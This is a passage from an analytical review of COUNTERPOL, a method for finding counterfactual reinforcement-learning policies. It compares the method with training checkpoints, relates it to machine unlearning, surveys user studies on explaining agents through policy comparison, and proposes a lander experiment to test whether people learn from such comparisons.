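Developers usually save copies of an agent during training, and these checkpoints provide comparisons without extra work. For the upward targets, it is hard to see what COUNTERPOL adds. Deshmukh and colleagues could have kept training their half-trained lander, saved it when it averaged 100 and again at 150, and compared those copies with the original. COUNTERPOL's upward search does much the same thing with a simpler training method and a penalty that may have little effect. The later checkpoints have the advantage of also showing what training actually did next.

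COUNTERPOL is more useful when there is no suitable checkpoint. An agent that has finished training has no later versions, and someone who bought the agent may not have earlier ones either. Checkpoints also seldom have exactly the desired return, but a small difference, such as a lander averaging 104 instead of 100, matters to few explanations.

For downward targets, we may well learn different things from the two comparisons. Pouget and colleagues compared a *CartPole* policy that earned 200, the maximum return in their version, with a copy from earlier in training that earned 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the tenth of states ranked most important. The agent seems to have learned the most important decisions first, so the earlier policy was worse mainly in less important ones. This result comes from one pair of policies in one simple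 environment, and Pouget and colleagues call it initial work.

To lower the return with little change, the closest worse policy should instead go wrong where a small lapse loses the most points. In the earlier example, the lander nearly always brakes in time but often wastes fuel. A checkpoint from halfway through training might already brake well and waste even more fuel, while the closest worse policy would brake slightly less reliably. An engineer would learn from the checkpoint what the agent mastered last, and from the closest worse policy where it is most fragile. The second lesson seems more valuable for safety, and it is probably the best reason to do a counterfactual search. But it depends on the search finding a close policy, which is hard to confirm without the missing distances.

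The paper lacks the baselines that would settle this. If the nearest checkpoint were about as close to the original policy as COUNTERPOL's policy is, and restoring decisions identified the same important states, the search would be unnecessary.

### Lower returns and unlearning

Deshmukh and colleagues call the deliberately worsened policies "a robust way to unlearn" skills, and give the original lander's slow start as an example of something an agent might need to forget. Machine unlearning is a separate field that usually aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after a user asks to have their data deleted.

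Whether a lower return counts as unlearning depends on the definition. *Data Duplication* (2025) explains that researchers who want an agent to forget one of several training environments treat forgetting as equivalent to performing badly there. A lower return comes close to meeting this definition, but the agent must also keep its ability in the other environments, and COUNTERPOL was only tested on one environment at a time.

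Other tests are stricter. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) checks whether someone can reconstruct the forgotten environment from the agent's behaviour. In a small grid world, the reconstruction was 50% correct before unlearning and 20% correct afterwards. In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) require the result to be indistinguishable from what training would have produced without the deleted user. They prove that this is possible with a fraction of the computation needed for retraining, though only in environments with finitely many states and actions. A downward search doesn't attempt anything like this, because it only aims for a particular return, and an agent that had never learned a skill might well have had a different one.

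The simplified landing shows that an agent's average return can fall because it uses a skill less often, even if it has not lost the skill. The average falls from 50 to 0 if the agent fires its main engine with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7, but whenever it fires in steady air, it lands as safely as before.

A counterfactual policy is supposed to keep as much of the original as possible, which is a disadvantage for unlearning because no trace should remain of what the agent has to forget. Such traces are hard to remove even with methods designed to do so. *TrajDeleter* (2024) reports an audit of simulated one-legged robots that were supposed to forget 1% of their training recordings. On average, the audit still detected 74% of these recordings after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% after a purpose-built method and 2% after retraining without them.

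Another way to look for traces of a removed skill is to measure how fast a model relearns it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training text to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed. One removal method was gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the unwanted skill. It loosely resembles COUNTERPOL's downward search, which trains with the rewards negated.

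*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. Further training quickly stopped the networks from using certain rules, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. Until those representations faded, the networks could relearn most of the rules far faster than new networks learned them. After long enough training, most of this advantage disappeared. The experiment used language models, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a lander. If the same holds there, a search that stops as soon as the return has fallen far enough would leave the agent's skill suppressed but easy to recover.

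Unlearning should also leave everything else intact, which has proved difficult in robots. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested a method that subtracts the change that training on one skill made to a robot model's parameters. In one case, success at the unwanted skill fell to 0% while success at a second skill stayed at 90%, but the method removed one skill and kept the other in only two of five pairs. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) used gradient ascent to try to remove one user's harmful corrections from a simulated robot arm, and this lowered the arm's success at its task from 76% to 54%.

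That last result would meet COUNTERPOL's criterion for success if the target were 54%, because a downward target requires only a drop in performance. The removal of the lander's slow start was also incidental, one of the changes the search made while pursuing a target return of 0. To remove a habit on purpose, one would need to specify it, for instance with one of Rachum and colleagues' behaviour measures, and check separately that the lander can still do everything else. One would then retrain the altered lander with the ordinary rewards and see how soon the slow start came back, compared with how soon it appeared in a lander that had never had it.

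## Whether people learn from seeing two policies compared

Deshmukh and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the altered lander and walker themselves, and a limited search found no study that tested whether other people learn anything from a counterfactual policy. But researchers have tested people on other pairs of policies and on other counterfactual explanations of agents. The results are mixed and depend heavily on which moments people see.

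### Finding something to show

Running two policies side by side from the same start is a poor way to compare them if they differ only slightly. In the simplified landing, the original policy fires its engine in seven flights out of ten, and the counterfactual policy for a target of 100 fires in nine. If both fly in the same air with linked random draws, they act differently in only one flight in five. Someone who watches three pairs of flights has about an even chance of seeing no difference.

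Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, search for the moments where two agents disagree. One agent acts, and at every step their program checks which action the other would take. When the actions differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps in a copy of the simulation, and then the program goes back to where they parted. Most pairs of agents disagree far too often to show everything, so the program ranks the disagreements by

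|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

where s₁ and s₂ are the states the two agents have reached a few steps later, and V adds up both agents' estimates of how good a state is. Overtaking on the left instead of the right scores near zero if both agents end up in the same place. The viewer sees the five top-ranked clips, with both agents on the screen at once.

This would need changes for counterfactual policies. Amitai and Amir make each agent always take the action it rates highest. In the landing, both policies would then always fire, and the summary would be empty even though the policies average 50 and 100. Yao and colleagues' rule would catch this case because it also counts states where the action probabilities clearly differ. COUNTERPOL's policies also lack estimates of how good a state is (V), so getting these would take extra rollouts.

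Two policies can also disagree in a state where the choice matters a lot but which is rarely reached. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) accounts for this by running one policy from the start until it reaches a given state, then either continuing with it or switching to the other policy for the rest of the episode. The state's importance is how much switching changes the expected return from the start. In a small grid with a goal worth 1 point and a lava square worth −1, Lee compares an optimal policy, which goes the long way round, with one that takes the shortest path. A single wrong move loses the most points on the square beside the lava, at 0.066. But the optimal policy seldom goes there, so the most important square by Lee's measure is one next to the start, where switching policies changes the expected return by 0.029.

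For a counterfactual policy, this would be a version of the restoration test in which the original policy takes over from a certain point. But Lee's calculation requires a finite list of states and known probabilities, and the evaluation had no human participants.

Kobialka and colleagues give written instructions that list the changed probabilities. Such a list can show a shift from 0.7 to 0.9, which a short video can't. But it helps only when the states have meaningful names, such as the stages of a loan application, and not when each state is eight numbers describing a lander. Kobialka and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

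### Which agent is better, and what it does differently

Amitai and Amir tested their summaries by asking 74 people to pick the better player in pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. One group watched moments where the two agents disagreed, while the other watched separate clips of each agent's most important moments. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs. In the separate clips, the best agent hopped between logs, which some viewers took for indecision.

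Someone who asks for a counterfactual policy already knows which policy scores higher, because they chose the target. They want to know what the new policy does differently, and the evidence that people learn this from comparisons is weaker. In a second study, 45 people watched cars whose agents had been trained with different rewards, and judged which traits were stronger in which agent. The disagreement clips had a significant advantage over separate clips of each agent for only one of the two pairs. That advantage was mostly luck, because the separate clips of one agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, which the other agent preferred.

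### Keeping or rejecting an update

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people compare two versions of an agent they were helping to train. The agent moved through a small grid and collected coloured balls, worth 4 points if blue, 2 if green and −2 if red. It lost 3 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent, corrected actions they disagreed with, and received an update. Most of them then compared the old and new policies and chose which to keep. Solomon and colleagues warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

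They recruited 308 people and kept 280 after exclusions, in four groups:

- 62 people watched both policies on the board where they had just given feedback.
- 76 watched them on a random board.
- 73 watched them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.
- 69 only read a notice that the agent had changed, and got the new policy without a choice.

Solomon and colleagues scored each decision on the feedback board and on the average of 18 boards. Across the 18 boards, people who saw the most contrasting board made the best decisions. Their advantage was largest for harmful updates, which they judged correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the feedback board again.

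The second figure is low, given that guessing would be right half the time. People may assume that their feedback helps. But some harmful updates probably improved play on the feedback board, and people watching it would have seen a real improvement without being able to know about the other boards. In the group that only got a notice, 74% of updates raised the score on the feedback board, while 65% raised the average.

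The advantage was reversed when people judged the feedback board itself. When an update helped there, people who saw that board were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most contrasting board. The two groups did not differ reliably for harmful updates.

People who saw the most contrasting board also ended up with better final agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for the notice alone. The comparison with the notice-only group is somewhat unfair, because that group couldn't reject anything. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent should play a round for a bonus. The group with the most contrasting board was the only one in which people who chose the agent had clearly better agents than people who chose to play themselves.

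Satisfaction ratings did not match these results. They averaged 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the most contrasting one and 4.61 for a random one, with no significant differences. People who saw the same board even gave the demonstrations a higher rating for showing the effect of their feedback (5.06) than people who saw the most contrasting board (4.55).

Solomon and colleagues probably overstate the statistical significance of their results. For groups of 73 and 62 people, their test statistic can't exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526, but they report 24,771 for the main comparison. The test must have counted rounds instead of people, which treats one person's five decisions as independent. A gap of 30 percentage points on harmful updates is still likely to be real.

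Showing viewers only the most contrasting board can also mislead them. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the eighteenth, the average score rises by 0.67, but viewers see only the loss.

Solomon and colleagues had trained six policies in advance, with different preferences for balls and lava, and each update switched to one that agreed well with the participant's corrections. These updates were not minimal changes, and the policies may head for different balls, which is easy to see. A counterfactual policy is supposed to differ from the original as little as its target allows, so an ordinary scene should reveal even less of the difference, and the choice of scene should matter more. Deshmukh and colleagues showed their landers on three surfaces, and could have picked the surfaces where the average returns differed most.

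The measure of success applies less well to counterfactual policies. Participants judged which policy was better, but nobody asked them what had changed or what the old agent's score had depended on.

### More confidence without more skill

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents the method most similar to a counterfactual policy among those tested in a user study. The method takes the actions that led to a car crash and searches for a similar sequence that avoids it. Sixty people studied ten crashes. Half saw which action to change and what to do instead, while the other half saw only which action to change. Both groups then had to diagnose nine new crashes without help.

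| | Saw the alternative action | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Found a way to avoid the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Seeing the alternative made no measurable difference to people's performance, but it made them more confident, and they rated the explanations as more useful. This is discouraging because the alternative behavior is what a counterfactual policy adds to recordings of the original. But the participants were not experts, and Gajcin and Dusparic think the task may have been too complex for them. They hope to test experts next.

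Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, got better results by combining two explanations. One was a video showing a car's actual path next to the one it would have taken if it had started with its second-best action and then followed its usual policy. The other was a bar chart showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected. Participants judged which of two things, such as speed or changing lanes, an agent prioritized. In one study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation (videos, charts or both), and in another, 49 people saw all three.

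| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips only | 31% | – |
| Alternative path | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative path and bar chart | 64% | 63% |

Only the combination scored above 50%, which is what guessing would score if the questions had only two possible answers. But 26 of the 49 people who tried all three ranked it last. For a counterfactual policy, the scores suggest adding a breakdown of the rewards to the recordings, such as how many points each lander loses to fuel, tilt and crashes.

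Amitai and colleagues also found that changing one action often had no lasting effect, because the car soon returned to its old path. A counterfactual policy has less of this problem, since it can act differently for the whole episode.

Plain recordings can also mislead people. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a small grid world and tested whether people could recognise its behaviour from another room, where it usually failed. They use "counterfactual" to mean unusual starting points, with the policy unchanged. People who saw ten ordinary recordings picked the right continuation out of three only 4% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. Those who saw recordings from varied starting points picked it 36% of the time. These figures are rough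 because each group had only ten people. When asked to predict whether the agent would succeed, the groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant differences. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

### Measuring what people can do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call on researchers to measure people's performance as well as their opinions, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. They suggest asking people to predict an agent's next action or pick its goal from a list, and including a group that gets no explanation. They label one of their proposed tasks "counterfactual policy", but in it, people identify which change in the state would make the agent act differently. Rachum and colleagues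 also recommend objective user studies for comparing explanations of behaviour.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, evaluated explanations of agents that play the video game Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. A hundred participants then had to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

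People were most accurate, at 53.0%, when the explanation was a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training. Accuracy was 34.9% with a forecast of the agent's future rewards, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with an image highlighting what influenced that action. How well people thought they understood an explanation was unrelated to their accuracy. A video of the agent acting is therefore a strong baseline for testing counterfactual policies.

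Many evaluations still involve no people. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, use computed measures such as proximity, sparsity and running time to compare four ways of finding counterfactual states for a bike-sharing agent. Such measures are useful for checking an algorithm, but people don't always prefer the closer counterfactual. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the counterfactuals participants preferred for a classifier matched those selected by proximity in only 63.81% of cases.

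### An experiment for counterfactual policies

A direct test could use a lander with a known flaw. The researchers might train a competent lander and then make it respond too weakly to sideways drift near the ground. They would know the right answer and wouldn't have to infer it from the recordings. Everyone would watch some flights by this lander, followed by one of four things:

- more flights by the same lander
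- flights by a checkpoint from further training, with an average return 50 points higher
- flights by a counterfactual policy with the same higher return
- flights by a policy that also has this return but is much further from the original.

The last group is there to test whether closeness helps. If people learn just as much from the distant policy, there is little point in searching for a close one. If they learn just as much from the checkpoint, ordinary training is enough to produce a useful comparison policy. All groups should watch for the same length of time, and the researchers should choose the comparison flights by the same rule, such as the starting pushes for which the two policies' average returns differ most. Otherwise, one group could learn more only because it watched for longer or saw more informative flights.

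Participants would then see new starting positions and predict whether the original lander will come down left of the flags, between them, right of them or out of view. Because its policy is random, the researchers would fly it many times from each position and count its most common outcome as correct. Finally, participants would pick the flaw from a list of four and rate their confidence. It's important to ask about the original because people who have watched two landers might attribute the better one's habits to it. They will also have seen less of the original than the group that watched only that lander.

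The study would need roughly 300 people, similar to the study by Solomon and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% correct predictions, each group needs about 390 independent answers. If everyone makes ten predictions, and answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, that takes about 74 people per group. Each person answers the question about the flaw only once, so the study could detect only much larger differences in those answers.

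A second version should lower the return, because a counterfactual search has the greatest advantage over a checkpoint there. Participants would compare the lander with either a slightly worse counterfactual policy or an earlier checkpoint, then choose which of several small lapses would reduce the original's score the most. The researchers could find the answer by introducing each lapse in the simulator. Running both versions with people who train agents professionally would also be worthwhile, since they are the most likely users and nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public recruited online.
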